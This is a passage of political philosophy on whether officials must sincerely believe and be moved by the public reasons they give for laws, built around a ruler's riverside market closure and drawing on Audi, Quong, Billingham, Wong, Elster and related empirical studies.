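All these arguments assume that a standard for laws affects how people ought to talk about them. Vallier (2015), in *Public justification versus public deliberation*, rejects this assumption. He argues that the ideal of public justification places no restraint on how citizens deliberate. It applies to those who substantially affect the use of coercive power, namely political officials, and requires them to advance proposals that each person has sufficient reason to accept. He calls this requirement the Principle of Convergent Restraint and develops it for legislators.

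The public justification principle lends itself to this separation because it describes a relation between a law and the reasons people have. Honest debate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to stand in that relation. If a thousand traders talk nonsense about the flood risk, the closure is just as justified as it was before. An individual citizen's insincerity also hardly affects what the state does, so it is hard to see how it could make a law illegitimate.

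The best reply is that officials need citizens' help to meet Vallier's requirement. To advance proposals that everyone has sufficient reason to accept, officials must know what reasons people have, and they learn much of this from what people say. Suppose some traders, hoping for compensation, falsely claim that their religion forbids trading on the hill. An official who believes them may drop a proposal that everyone in fact had sufficient reason to accept. Public argument also influences which policies officials choose. On this reply, honest deliberation by citizens supports the justification of laws but is not part of what it means for a law to be justified. Like Schwartzman's answer to Golding, the reply treats honesty as a means, so it would no longer apply if officials had a better way of finding out what people have reason to accept.

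Rulers are in a different position from ordinary citizens because Vallier's principle applies directly to officials. As he words it, the principle concerns the proposal and not the official's state of mind, so the ruler in case C complies with it. But he complies by luck, since he thinks the danger too small to justify the closure and has no other ground for believing that every trader has sufficient reason to accept it. An official guided by the principle would have to form a view about what the traders have reason to accept, and act on that view. So even after the separation, a conscientious official must believe that everyone subject to the law has sufficient reason to accept it, though she need not find each of those reasons convincing herself.

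## Must they also be moved by those reasons?

The ruler in case B rightly believes that the flood risk justifies closing the market, but closes it for another reason. Anyone who thinks this makes the closure wrong needs the motivation requirement to explain why.

### Audi's two principles

The requirement comes largely from work on religion in politics. In *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society* (1993), Audi argues that individuals should separate religion from some of their political conduct, much as the state separates itself from churches. He sets out two principles for people who advocate or support a law or policy that restricts what people may do.

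The *principle of secular rationale* gives them a prima facie obligation (one that weightier considerations can override) not to do so unless they have, and are willing to offer, adequate secular reason for their support. The *principle of secular motivation* adds a prima facie obligation to withhold support unless adequate secular reason also sufficiently motivates them. A reason is secular if its force does not depend on God's existence, theology or the word of a religious authority.

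Audi imagines a group that, for religious reasons, wants a law requiring circumcision. Its members might cite statistics on cervical cancer among the wives of uncircumcised men. Audi thinks the members should not offer these statistics if they are neither convinced nor moved by them, because the figures would only hide their religious motive. He addresses his principles to voters, legislators, judges and administrators, though he thinks the principles apply more strongly in a statehouse than in a classroom.

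In the riverside market example, "secular" covers too much. The ruler who thinks haggling coarsens people has a secular reason, and so does the ruler who wants to scatter the opposition. Audi could say the second reason is inadequate. The first might be adequate by his standard, yet many townspeople reasonably reject the view of the good life behind it. The motivation requirement therefore works better for rulers if it refers to public reasons instead of secular ones.

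### What counts as being moved

Audi requires people to have at least one secular reason that is "motivationally sufficient", which means roughly that they would act on it even if their other reasons disappeared. They may also have religious reasons, think them more important and feel them more strongly. Those religious reasons may even be enough to move them without the secular one, as long as they aren't necessary.

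There are three ways to understand the claim that a reason moved someone. On the *some-part* test, the reason only has to have contributed to the decision. On Audi's *enough-alone* test, it would have produced the decision by itself. On the *difference* test, the decision would have changed without it.

To compare them, suppose that a ruler cares about both the flood risk and the opposition, and closes the market if their combined force reaches 10. The numbers measure how strongly each consideration motivates the ruler, regardless of its merits.

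| Ruler | Force of flood risk | Force of wish to scatter opponents | Did flood risk play some part? | Was it enough alone? | Would the decision have changed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood risk a makeweight | 4 | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Both needed | 6 | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Either enough | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only flood risk enough | 10 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The some-part test is too lenient. It passes the ruler for whom flood risk is a makeweight, although politics settled the matter.

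The difference test can fail when either motive is enough on its own. This ruler would still close the market if we took away either the flood risk or the opponents, so the test implies that neither moved him, even though they were his only motives.

Audi's test handles this case, but it may fail when a reason is held in reserve. Suppose that, before reading the engineers' report on flood risk, a ruler decides to close the market to scatter his opponents. Without opponents, he would have read the report and closed the market because of it. The flood risk would have been enough alone to motivate the closure, but it had no influence on his decision. The requirement should therefore combine two of the tests, so that the public reason must both influence the decision and be enough alone to motivate it.

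A ruler for whom either motive is enough passes even the combined test, though he would also have wanted to close a perfectly safe market. A stricter rule would add that no *unacceptable* reason may be enough alone, and only the ruler in the last row would satisfy both conditions. Audi rejects such a rule for citizens. Under it, a believer who supports laws against theft for good secular reasons would be doing wrong if the Ten Commandments alone would have led him to support them. The stricter rule is more attractive for a ruler, who has guards to enforce his decisions.

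### Audi's grounds

Some of Audi's arguments concern character. He holds that we can criticise people for their thoughts and attitudes as well as their deeds, and that someone who does their duty for a selfish reason earns no moral praise. This explains why the townspeople might think badly of the ruler in case B, but not why they should think badly of the closure. Audi seems to accept this, since he describes his principles as ideals of citizenship and not as limits on anyone's rights. In *Religious Accommodation, Social Justice, and Public Education*, Audi (2015) writes of "wrongs within rights", such as when people wrongly fail to give to charity though they have a right to keep their money.

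His account of coercion in the 1993 article may go further. On this account, coercing someone *for a given reason* to do something is fully justified only if they are morally obligated to do it, the matter is important and likely to affect others, and, if fully rational and informed, they would do it, or tend to, for that reason or a closely related one. So a state may make people pay taxes, but it may not make them stop smoking unless their smoking significantly affects others.

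If the "given reason" is the one the ruler acted on, motive becomes part of the justification. Well-informed traders would leave the riverbank to avoid drowning, but not to weaken a political party they support, so the closure in case B would lack full justification. The phrase may instead refer only to the consideration that supports the coercion, in which case the closure meets the standard. Audi's wording allows both readings, and he does not use the point to defend the motivation principle.

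In an earlier article (1989), Audi argued that it "smack[s] of manipulation" to offer reasons that do not move the speaker to get others to do what the speaker wants. A ruler could meet this objection, like other objections to deception, by admitting the real motive. But Audi also argued there that agreements reached in this way are fortuitous and unstable, and admitting the motive does not solve that problem. Suppose the traders accept the closure and then build a flood wall. They expect the market to reopen, but the ruler in case B will look for another reason to keep it shut.

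### Neblo's argument that motive matters

In *Motive Matters*, the political scientist Michael Neblo is concerned more with whether public reason limits anyone than with character. Reasonable people disagree on almost every live political question, so respectable arguments exist for several policies. A man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people can give one of those arguments instead. Neblo says that public reason may reduce the number of "why's" without changing the "what's", meaning that people have fewer arguments to choose from but support the same policies.

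He distinguishes two constraints a theory might impose. Under the *weak sincerity constraint*, speakers must sincerely believe that their reasons do not depend on a particular religious or philosophical outlook, that others would reasonably recognise this, and that someone could reasonably give the reasons significant weight. The opponent of affirmative action meets this constraint, since the arguments he borrows are respectable.

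Neblo states the *strong sincerity constraint* in two ways. The first requires speakers to offer the strongest set of public reasons they know, a demand Schwartzman rejects for judges. The second requires them to set their wider outlook aside, work out which policy the public reasons favour, and support it even if a reasonable person could use public reasons to defend the policy they prefer. If the opponent of affirmative action did this, he would find his opposition weakened or gone. But as worded, the second version sets aside only a comprehensive religious or philosophical doctrine, and Neblo stresses that the man's dislike is not one. The constraint must also cover ordinary prejudice if it is to apply to him.

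Despite the paper's title, the strong constraint is mainly a test of judgement. The ruler in case B might pass it, because he could set his hostility aside, consider the public reasons and still conclude that the market should close. Neblo also exempts decisions with more than one sufficient basis. If a majority is sincerely committed to acceptable arguments but also has ugly motives that lead to the same conclusion, he thinks it shows a kind of respect by citing only the arguments. He objects to decisions that people would have reversed if they had relied only on arguments they were sincerely committed to. He thinks imposing such a decision "via polite lies" is gratuitous disrespect.

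Neblo's example involving officials comes from Alabama, where a constitutional convention in 1901 took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes. Delegates openly said they wanted to establish white supremacy. The US Supreme Court struck the provision down in 1985. According to Neblo, the legislature then debated similar measures, offered only acceptable reasons, and disenfranchised even more people. He concedes that racial motives may have played no significant part the second time, though he doubts it. He thinks a public philosophy must at least let citizens raise the question. A speaker's motive can discredit their use of an argument even though it cannot refute the argument itself.

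Someone who cares only about sufficient reasons could reply that we can condemn the Alabama law without asking about motive if it disenfranchises people without a good enough reason. This reply works when the public reasons clearly support one policy. Neblo is more persuasive when those reasons leave several policies open, because a hidden preference may then determine which policy people have to live under.

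### Does the requirement aim at the wrong thing?

Fumagalli (2023), in *A More Liberal Public Reason Liberalism*, argues that the motivation principle is untenable and that liberals should drop it rather than repair it. One of his objections is that the line between religious and secular reasons does not match the line between non-public and public ones. This objection no longer applies if the principle refers to "public" reasons instead of "secular" ones. His main objection, that the reasons for and against a law do not change with the motives of its supporters, still applies. It resembles Golding's objection about belief.

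He imagines a citizen who supports a law requiring a 24-hour waiting period before non-urgent late-term abortions. She offers secular arguments that she sincerely thinks sufficient, but her motive is religious and she would support the law even if those arguments failed. If the arguments succeed, everyone has adequate reason to accept the law, but under Audi's principle she still should not support it.

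Audi can agree that the law is justified, because his principle describes a duty of the citizen. But the duty is odd. Suppose the ruler in case B realises the night before a flood that he cares only about scattering his opponents. He cannot simply decide to care about the flood. He can only close the market or leave it open, and if he leaves it open, people may drown. Audi's obligation is prima facie, so the danger can outweigh it, but then it is outweighed in exactly the cases where the public reason is most urgent. An official would often do better to pass the decision to someone else.

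In another of Fumagalli's examples, the citizen announces that her motives are religious. She adds that if others refute her secular arguments, she will either find better ones or stop supporting the rule. She is plainly not insincere, but she may fail Audi's test, since without her religion she might have no interest in the subject. Secular reasons still limit what she does, because she will give up the cause if she cannot find any. This suggests that a public reason could serve its purpose by stopping bad proposals, even if the person making them has other motives. Many people would accept an ambitious ruler who reliably dropped every order he could not justify.

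*Why Adequate Secular Motivation Matters* finds Audi's defence of the principle inadequate, although its title suggests agreement with him. It argues that most of his grounds already support the weaker demand for adequate secular reasons, and that demanding secular motives would in some cases undermine the goals of a secular political philosophy.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon raises a more general challenge. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he argues that an agent's intentions seldom determine whether an action is permissible. Someone deciding whether they may do something needs to look at the considerations for and against it, which are usually facts about the world and other people. The ruler should study the river to find out whether he may close the market. His motives matter when we separately assess how well he made the decision and what it reveals about his attitude to the traders.

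Scanlon allows exceptions. Intentions can help predict what a person will do next, which can affect what others have reason to accept. They can also matter when the value of an action depends on why someone does it, as with a show of friendship. The motive for closing a market doesn't matter in this way to most traders, who care mainly about the flood and their income. It might matter to the opposition, because an order meant to silence them expresses a judgement about their standing as citizens.

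### How well people know what moved them

The motivation requirement asks people to examine their own motives, and psychologists have found that they can do this badly. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments on how people explain their own behaviour. In one of their own, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves by applying a plausible theory about what causes such behaviour, as an outside observer would.

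Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this more directly in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each. On three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

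It also appears in politics. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall and colleagues secretly altered voters' answers to a questionnaire on issues that divided the left and right, then asked them to explain their views. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) reports that voters detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers. But when Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces for *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps if a trained interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen.

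These experiments give reason to doubt people's confident explanations of their own choices, but they do not show that people never know their motives. No shopper could have discovered the effect of position from a single choice, because it appears only across many shoppers. A ruler who holds meetings about how to scatter the opposition knows that he wants to scatter it. Self-knowledge is more doubtful when motives are mixed, because the ruler has to judge whether he would have acted on the flood risk alone.

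Audi anticipates the difficulty. He asks people only to list their significant reasons, consider the weight of each when one or more is religious, and imagine whether each would move them on its own. He expects their opponents to help by asking awkward questions. The stockings experiment casts doubt on whether people can imagine this reliably, since shoppers denied an influence even when someone named it. Audi accepts that conscientious people may still misjudge their motives. He can reasonably demand an honest effort to find out what moves them, which is less than demanding that the right reason actually move them.

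### Are rulers different?

Critics of the requirement mostly have ordinary citizens in mind. Fumagalli worries that it asks too much of them and might alienate people who would otherwise support liberal institutions. These worries apply less to rulers, who usually seek their positions and have staff to help them examine a decision.

Rulers also hold power on behalf of others. Suppose a trustee invests an orphan's money in a sound company because its director has promised the trustee's son a job. Even if the orphan loses nothing, the trustee has misused his position, because he was given the power to use it for the orphan. Likewise, if a town lets its ruler use guards only for public purposes, he exceeds his authority when he sends them out for private ones. This fits Scanlon's view, since the limits of a person's authority bear on what that person may do. But the town could instead let its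 ruler do anything that an adequate public reason supports, whatever his motive, so it needs some ground for preferring the narrower grant of authority.

Repeated decisions can show why a ruler's motives matter even when each decision is justified. Suppose a town has 40 meeting places, all dangerous enough to justify closure, and the opposition uses 10 of them. If the ruler closes one of those 10, the choice could easily be innocent, because a random choice would hit one of them a quarter of the time. If the first five closures are all places the opposition uses, the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 2,600. Each order rests on a sufficient reason, and each group has to move for its own safety, but the ruler has used the orders together to drive one party out of public life.

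A critic could condemn this pattern as unequal treatment without mentioning motive, and that is often the better complaint because it is easier to prove. Neblo doubts that repetition does much to expose bad faith, because clever people can nearly always find a difference between two cases. The ruler might say that one hall had rotten beams and another stood nearer the water. Such explanations become less believable as the list grows, but by then the opposition may have nowhere left to meet. The town therefore has a reason, even before the pattern appears, to care about its ruler's motives.

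The same list helps with the problem of self-knowledge. A voter may decide a question like this once in a lifetime and have only introspection to go on, but a ruler who has closed five halls can look at who used them. That is better evidence of his motives than anything he is likely to remember about his state of mind, and he has little excuse for not checking it.

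## Can one sincerely offer a reason one rejects?

So far the ruler has given every trader the same reason. In a town with several religions and philosophies, he could instead offer each group a reason drawn from its own beliefs, though he might think many of those reasons false. Quong considers this insincere, but defenders of the convergence view see it as a way of respecting people who disagree.

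### One law and three reasons

The political theorist Paul Billingham, who defends the convergence view in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, imagines three citizens who support a proposed law to pay an income to the long-term unemployed. The first follows the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought people may take unowned things as private property only if this leaves nobody worse off than before. She believes that without the income, private property would leave the unemployed worse off in this way. The second follows Rawls, who thought economic inequalities must benefit the worst off as much as possible. The third is a Christian who cites the Bible's commands to help the poor.

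On the convergence view, the law is justified to all three because each has a sufficient reason for it. Consensus theorists disagree about how much the three must share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong version, in which everyone must have the same reasons, and a weak version, which it attributes to Rawls. In the weak version, one citizen may support a law to promote equal opportunity and another to protect religious freedom, as long as everyone can accept both as valid considerations. The Christian's biblical argument fails this test, though she could also cite a public reason such as relieving hardship.

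Rawls insists on shared reasons because justifying institutions to groups "here and there until all are covered" does not give citizens a basis they can share. In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, Vallier (2010) replies that this consensus view shows less respect for pluralism and liberty. He argues that it keeps the convictions of religious communities out of public justification, and he thinks it may threaten religious exemptions from some laws.

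### Why Quong thinks Alf is insincere

Quong's objection to the convergence view, as Billingham reports it, applies his sincerity principle to Alf and Betty, who support the same law. Each has only one reason to support it, which comes from his or her own religious or philosophical doctrine. The argument has five steps.

1. Alf may support the law only if he reasonably believes that he is justified in supporting it and that Betty is too.
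2. Betty's only reason rests on her doctrine.
3. Alf thinks her doctrine is false, so he also rejects the reason she draws from it.
4. Nobody is justified in supporting a law for a false reason, however carefully they have reasoned.
5. Alf must therefore think that Betty is not justified in supporting the law, so he cannot sincerely support it himself.

Betty must think the same about Alf. The problem would not arise if they relied on shared reasons, and Quong concludes that public justification requires such reasons.

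The fourth step is the most controversial. Billingham tests it with the example of Charles, who avoids pork because he accepts the authority of the Torah, and Deborah, who does not accept it. Quong holds that justification needs sound premises as well as good inferences, so Deborah would have to say that Charles is not justified in thinking he should avoid pork. Billingham thinks she can say that Charles has a valid reason, given his faith, even though she thinks his faith is mistaken.

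### Justified by one's own lights

Billingham makes two changes to the argument. First, because citizens can hardly know whether every other citizen is justified in supporting a law, he weakens the condition about Betty. Alf now meets it as long as he doesn't believe that the law *cannot* be justified to her. This change doesn't answer Quong by itself, since Alf rejects Betty's only reason and may well conclude that the law cannot be justified to her.

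The argument depends mostly on the second change. Billingham argues that a belief can be justified even if it rests on a false premise. Aristotle, for example, was justified in believing that the sun went round the earth, given the evidence he had. Under what Billingham calls *open justification*, a belief is justified to Betty if she could properly infer it from her present beliefs and values, once we correct her obvious mistakes and add information she could easily obtain. If her reason meets this standard, Alf can sincerely say that the law is justified to her.

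Quong accepts that people can be justified in this sense, but he thinks sincerity requires Alf to believe Betty is "justified full stop". He also objects that the convergence view depends on a moderate relativism about reasons, which many reasonable people reject. Wong, who defends the consensus view in *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, thinks this second objection fails, because a Catholic and an atheist can both believe that there is one truth and that the other is wrong about it, while each sees how the other's conclusion follows from the other's doctrine.

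Billingham also argues that a law supported by shared reasons may not be justified to everyone. Suppose Anthony and Belinda both value equality and freedom of choice, and a proposed law would increase equality but restrict choice. Anthony thinks the gain in equality outweighs the lost freedom, but Belinda's conception of justice gives her decisive reason to reject the law. Quong would still count the law as justified to her, because she and Anthony disagree only about how to weigh values they both accept. Quong's view therefore permits Anthony to support a law that he knows Belinda has decisive reason to reject by her own standards, even though Alf at least supports a law that Betty has good reason to accept by hers.

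Billingham limits the reasons that Alf can rely on. Betty's reason must be intelligible to Alf, meaning that he can see how it follows from her beliefs, so her word that she has a reason is not enough. Even a mystic's claim to perceive God's commands might be intelligible to him, if it fits a reasonably coherent outlook. The reason also must not rest on factual claims that Alf knows to be false. Someone today who thinks that the sun goes round the earth could easily learn otherwise, so nobody can justify a law to them by appealing to that belief.

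This explanation works less well for rulers, who often control the evidence. Suppose the ruler has locked away a second engineers' report, which proves that the danger is small. The traders cannot easily obtain it, so they may be reasoning well when they accept the flood argument. Billingham's limit still rules out the ruler's conduct, because the ruler knows that the argument rests on false information. But the conduct must be wrong because of what the ruler knows, whether or not the traders could have found the report. The weakened condition about Betty is also too lenient for rulers. A ruler can meet it by taking care never to learn what the traders believe, and so never forming the belief that the closure cannot be justified to them.

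Billingham's conditions can also separate the two rulers in case C, who both think the flood risk is too small to justify the closure. Suppose they think the engineers are too cautious but know of no error in the report. Traders who trust the engineers are then openly justified in accepting the closure. The benevolent ruler meets both conditions, since he believes he is also justified in supporting it, on the ground that haggling coarsens people. The self-serving ruler fails the first condition if he knows that scattering his opponents does not justify the closure. This matches the common view that he is the worse of the two, which Rawls's criterion does not explain. But the benevolent ruler meets the conditions even if he pretends to believe the flood argument, because they govern what people may support, not what they say about their reasons.

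### Manipulating people with shared reasons

Tyndal accepts that some sincerity requirement may be valid, but denies that it would restrict people to shared reasons. In his example, Ari tells Sky that her beliefs commit her to supporting a policy. He knows that those beliefs are poorly formed and that the inferences are invalid, but he keeps pressing the argument. Ari is manipulating Sky, and a sincerity requirement should forbid this. But Ari could do the same with crime figures, so it makes no difference whether Sky's beliefs are religious. The ruler in case D manipulates the traders by citing flood risk, which is a public reason.

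Tyndal thinks consensus theorists confuse proposing a law with demanding that others obey it. When Alf argues for a law from his own religion, he tells others what he finds convincing and leaves them free to disagree. Tyndal also finds it strange to tell Sky, who agrees to a policy on religious grounds, that she must agree for a different reason. If everyone else agreed too, that requirement would undo an otherwise complete justification.

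He confines his argument to citizens who are not officials, and the distinction between proposing and demanding would do little to help a ruler, whose order to close the market is a demand that guards enforce. His point about manipulation does apply to rulers, since it concerns how a speaker treats the listener.

Tyndal keeps one restriction on reasons: they must meet shared standards of evidence and inference. A man who opposes a ban on littering because he intuits that litter raises property values therefore has no sufficient reason to reject the ban. Vallier asks only that other people see a reason as justified by the standards of the person who holds it, which can include divine revelation. A ruler who wants to justify laws to people by appealing to their own beliefs would have fewer reasons to choose from under Tyndal's test.

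### Arguing from other people's premises

Although Rawls rejects the convergence view, he lets people argue from beliefs they do not hold, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. An atheist might tell a believer that God sets limits to human liberty, and that one of these limits is religious toleration. She is trying to show the believer that his religion allows him to support a constitution that protects other faiths, without asserting the religious claim herself.

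Rawls requires conjecture to be sincere and not manipulative, so the atheist must explain her intentions openly and say that she does not assert the premises. He still does not count conjecture as public reasoning, because public justification starts "from premises we accept and think others could reasonably accept". Conjecture can help someone accept the terms of public debate, but the atheist would still need a public reason for any particular law.

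Schwartzman develops the idea in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) as a way of arguing with people who see a conflict between public reason and their own convictions. He defends it against the charges that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that those who use it lack the authority to interpret someone else's doctrine. His earlier definition of sincerity suggests an answer to the charge of insincerity, because the atheist says only that the believer's religion supports toleration, and she can believe that without believing the religion.

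She could still mislead him by quoting only the passages that favour toleration. Like Athanasius on the river, she would say nothing false. To be candid in the narrower sense, she would also have to mention the passages that oppose toleration, at least if the believer might not know them.

Politicians sometimes argue in a similar way. Wong gives the example of Senator Bernie Sanders, who used religious language at Liberty University, a Christian university, in 2015 to win support for his economic reforms. Wong allows this if officials also give public reasons, as Rawls's proviso requires. In *When Public Reason Fails Us*, an article about how citizens can assure one another of their commitment to justice, Kogelmann and Stich compare arguing from other people's convictions to a blood oath. Learning a stranger's religion well enough to argue from it takes effort that a cynic might not make.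 Arguing this way is weaker evidence of a ruler's good faith, because his staff can do the learning for him.

### Is it enough to admit one's disbelief?

Carey, in *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity* (2018), drops the demand that speakers believe their reasons and proposes instead an *honesty principle*, which Wong quotes. Anyone who offers a reason for a political proposal must publicly declare whether they believe it is a public reason sufficient to justify the proposal. The principle applies whether or not the reason is in fact public.

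Carey bases one argument on what Rawls calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary difficulties that lead reasonable people to different conclusions. Speakers face these difficulties too, so someone may offer an argument she thinks is flawed in order to find out whether she is wrong. Doing so does not imply that her listeners are unreasonable. Carey also thinks that honesty makes manipulation much less effective, because people who know that a speaker rejects an argument will examine it more carefully.

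He compares such a speaker to a utilitarian philosophy professor whose lectures on rival theories lead several students to reject utilitarianism. She does nothing wrong, even if she is certain utilitarianism is true, because her students expect to hear the best case for each theory.

Under the honesty principle, the ruler in case C may publish the flood argument if he declares that he doesn't think the danger is great enough to justify closing the market. But the principle, as worded, doesn't require him to say why he is closing it. The ruler in case B can truthfully declare that flood risk is a sufficient public reason and never mention his opponents. A ruler can therefore be honest about the reason he offers without disclosing the reason he acts on.

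Wong objects that Carey's principle suits private conversation better than government. Officials hold political power for the citizens who own it together, much as the trustee held the orphan's money. They must therefore act in the common interest and justify their decisions by standards that citizens share. An official who admits to using her office for her party's benefit is honest but still abuses her position. Officials who want to test a doubtful argument can do so in a university or a club, where nobody is about to base a law on it.

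Wong also rejects the comparison with the professor, who as a teacher should not be trying to produce a particular result. But a utilitarian legislator who persuades colleagues with arguments she thinks are false wants their votes. Wong thinks the legislator manipulates them even if she admits she doesn't believe the arguments, since she still uses her colleagues to get the outcome she wants.

This goes too far if she also tells them what she thinks is wrong with the arguments, because they then have what they need to resist her. But Carey's principle does not require her to tell them, since Ari could satisfy it by telling Sky that he doesn't think her reasons sufficient, without mentioning that her inferences are invalid. Speakers who offer arguments they reject should therefore also disclose any serious flaws they know of.

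Wong illustrates the duties of a trustee with Ada and Ben, who own a grocery shop together and take turns buying the stock. Ada returns with several large boxes of ice cream and explains that she loves chocolate. Ben may be happy with the purchase because he likes another flavour she bought, but she has spent the shop's money as if it were hers alone. Wong says that if Ada had told him that ice cream sells well, Ben would know that she respected him as a co-owner. He would not know this if she had thought of sales only when he asked. Ada's fault is in how she made the decision, so a better explanation afterwards would not correct it. The example therefore also counts against the ruler in case B.

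### Three announcements to the sect

Suppose floods threaten the stalls on the lower bank but not those on the upper steps. The upper traders belong to a sect that believes commerce profanes the river. They trade only because their rivals would otherwise take their customers, so they have their own reason to welcome a closure that applies to everyone. The ruler does not share their religion. He closes the market to protect the lower traders, and he closes all of it because his guards cannot keep half of it shut.

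The ruler could tell the sect that the river is sacred and let them think he believes it. He could say, "Your religion gives you reason to accept this, though it is not my reason," and stop there. Or he could say this and add that he is closing the market because of the floods. The table shows which of the four requirements each announcement meets, assuming that "not my reason" counts as admitting that he does not believe the river is sacred.

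| What the ruler says | Quong: he offers only arguments he thinks the sect is justified in accepting | Billingham: he believes the closure is justified to himself and does not believe it cannot be justified to the sect | Carey: he declares what he thinks of the reason | Wong: he gives a reason that everyone can assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The river is sacred" | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |
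| "It is not my reason" | Not met | Met | Met | Not met |
| "It is not my reason; mine is the floods" | Not met | Met | Met | Met |

Whether the ruler is open about his beliefs does not change the results for Quong and Billingham, because neither requirement depends on what he says he believes. But it matters to the sect. If he pretends to share their faith, they may expect him to protect the river in future, and so may not object when he lets someone build a mill on it. If he admits that he does not share their faith, they know they will have to persuade him.

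A ruler who admits that the reason he offers is not his own also gives people cause to ask what his own reason is. They have no cause to ask if he hides the difference. He may refuse to answer, but then everyone knows that he has refused. An honest answer does not make his reason acceptable, though.

"It is not my reason" also means something different when people disagree about facts. The ruler can reject the sect's religion and still accept that it gives its members a reason. In case C, he and the traders disagree about how dangerous the river is. If he tells them they have reason to accept the closure, he can mean only that their evidence supports it, although he thinks their evidence is misleading. He should tell them why he thinks so, since they are about to lose their market because of it.

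## Can hidden or insincere reasons for a good policy be defended?

A ruler may achieve less by being honest. If the ruler who dislikes haggling admits it, traders may fight a market closure that would have protected them from floods. Some writers therefore defend insincerity when it serves a good policy. One defence is that people who have to pretend to care about the public end up making fairer demands. The other is that a benevolent ruler can do more good by keeping his real principles secret.

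### How hypocrisy might make politics fairer

The political theorist Jon Elster asks why selfish people bother to argue about justice. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of a 1995 essay, he imagines an assembly whose members are rational and care only about their own interests. They could bargain instead, by exchanging threats and promises.

He gives several reasons why they might argue instead. Opponents may give way to a speaker who seems too principled to compromise. Members with nothing at stake may side with whoever has a good impartial argument. A social norm may also penalize people for pleading their own interest. All these reasons depend on some people really being impartial, because otherwise selfish speakers would gain nothing by imitating them.

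The pretence requires the speaker to give something up, because an argument that suits its user too well arouses suspicion. If the rich ask for a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, few people will believe it will eventually help the poor. The rich may do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some of the poor, which gives them less but is more likely to pass. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Powerful people moderate their demands to disguise them, so the results tend to be fairer than if they had used all their bargaining power.

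In *Alchemies of the Mind* (1999), Elster adds a consistency constraint. Speakers who adopt a principle because it suits them look like opportunists if they drop it once it stops suiting them. Suppose the self-serving ruler announces that nobody may trade below the third step of the quay from November to March, when the river floods. His brother's warehouse is also below the third step, so he must close it or explain why not. His opponents can still meet at the market all summer, whereas if he had openly set out to scatter them, he would have had no reason to reopen it in April.

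Disguising a policy's purpose sometimes does little to weaken its effect. Elster describes how Yale wanted fewer Jewish students in the 1920s but avoided an open quota after a scandal at Harvard. Instead, it adopted a policy of geographical diversity to reduce admissions from New York, where many Jews lived. This was less precise than a quota, since it could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt a Protestant from Hoboken, but it served the same purpose and was harder for critics to attack.

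Elster admits that his argument is speculative. He adds that speakers need consistency only to mislead people about their motives, since listeners may find an argument persuasive even when they know the speaker is selfish. He thinks closed doors are better than public debate, other things being equal, because people who have taken a stand in public find it hard to retreat, and rivals try to outbid each other for the crowd's approval, as they did in revolutionary Paris. The American constitutional convention of 1787 met in secret, and James Madison later said that this left members free to change their minds. But the southern states defended slavery there mainly by threatening to leave the Union, and made almost no attempt to show that it was right. Since secrecy encourages bargaining and publicity encourages argument, the practical choice is often between private bargaining and public argument,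 and Elster does not say which is better in general.

### Lobbyists in public and in private

If publicity civilises selfish people, they should sound less selfish when others are watching. The political scientist Daniel Naurin tested this on business lobbyists, who are presumably among the most self-interested speakers in politics. For *Deliberation behind closed doors* (2007), Naurin asked lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm how they would act in various scenarios, and compared their answers with previously confidential lobbying letters.

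Naurin found nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?* (2006), which draws on his doctoral research, reports that industry lobbyists stressed their group's selfish interests *more* in public than in private. Yet even in the most secretive meetings, successful lobbyists relied on arguments, not threats or deals. They apparently had to talk in a way that officials would respect, whether or not the public was listening.

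Naurin explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of audience. Citizens expect to hear why a policy is good for everyone, while constituents already know what they want and check that their representative is fighting for it. A lobbyist's public audience includes the companies that pay him, so he has a reason to sound tough. In *Backstage behaviour?* (2007), Naurin concludes that the results support negotiation theory, which predicts that publicity will harden positions, although it alone does not explain how lobbyists behave in private. Likewise, a ruler who depends on the shopkeepers up the hill might boast in public about closing the market if the shopkeepers want its customers.

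This is good evidence against the general claim that publicity makes selfish people talk about the common good, but weaker evidence about rulers, who may have to answer to a whole town. Naurin doubts how far the findings apply to other political actors, and notes that no one makes the final decision in lobbyists' meetings with officials.

Having to appeal to the public interest may also do little to restrain people. *Framing "the Public Interest"*, which compares four European lobbying campaigns, finds the idea flexible enough for businesses to attach their private interests to it. A ruler can likewise avoid inconsistency by keeping his principles vague. Saying "nobody may trade below the third step" would commit him to closing his brother's warehouse, so he can say "we must keep the riverside safe" instead.

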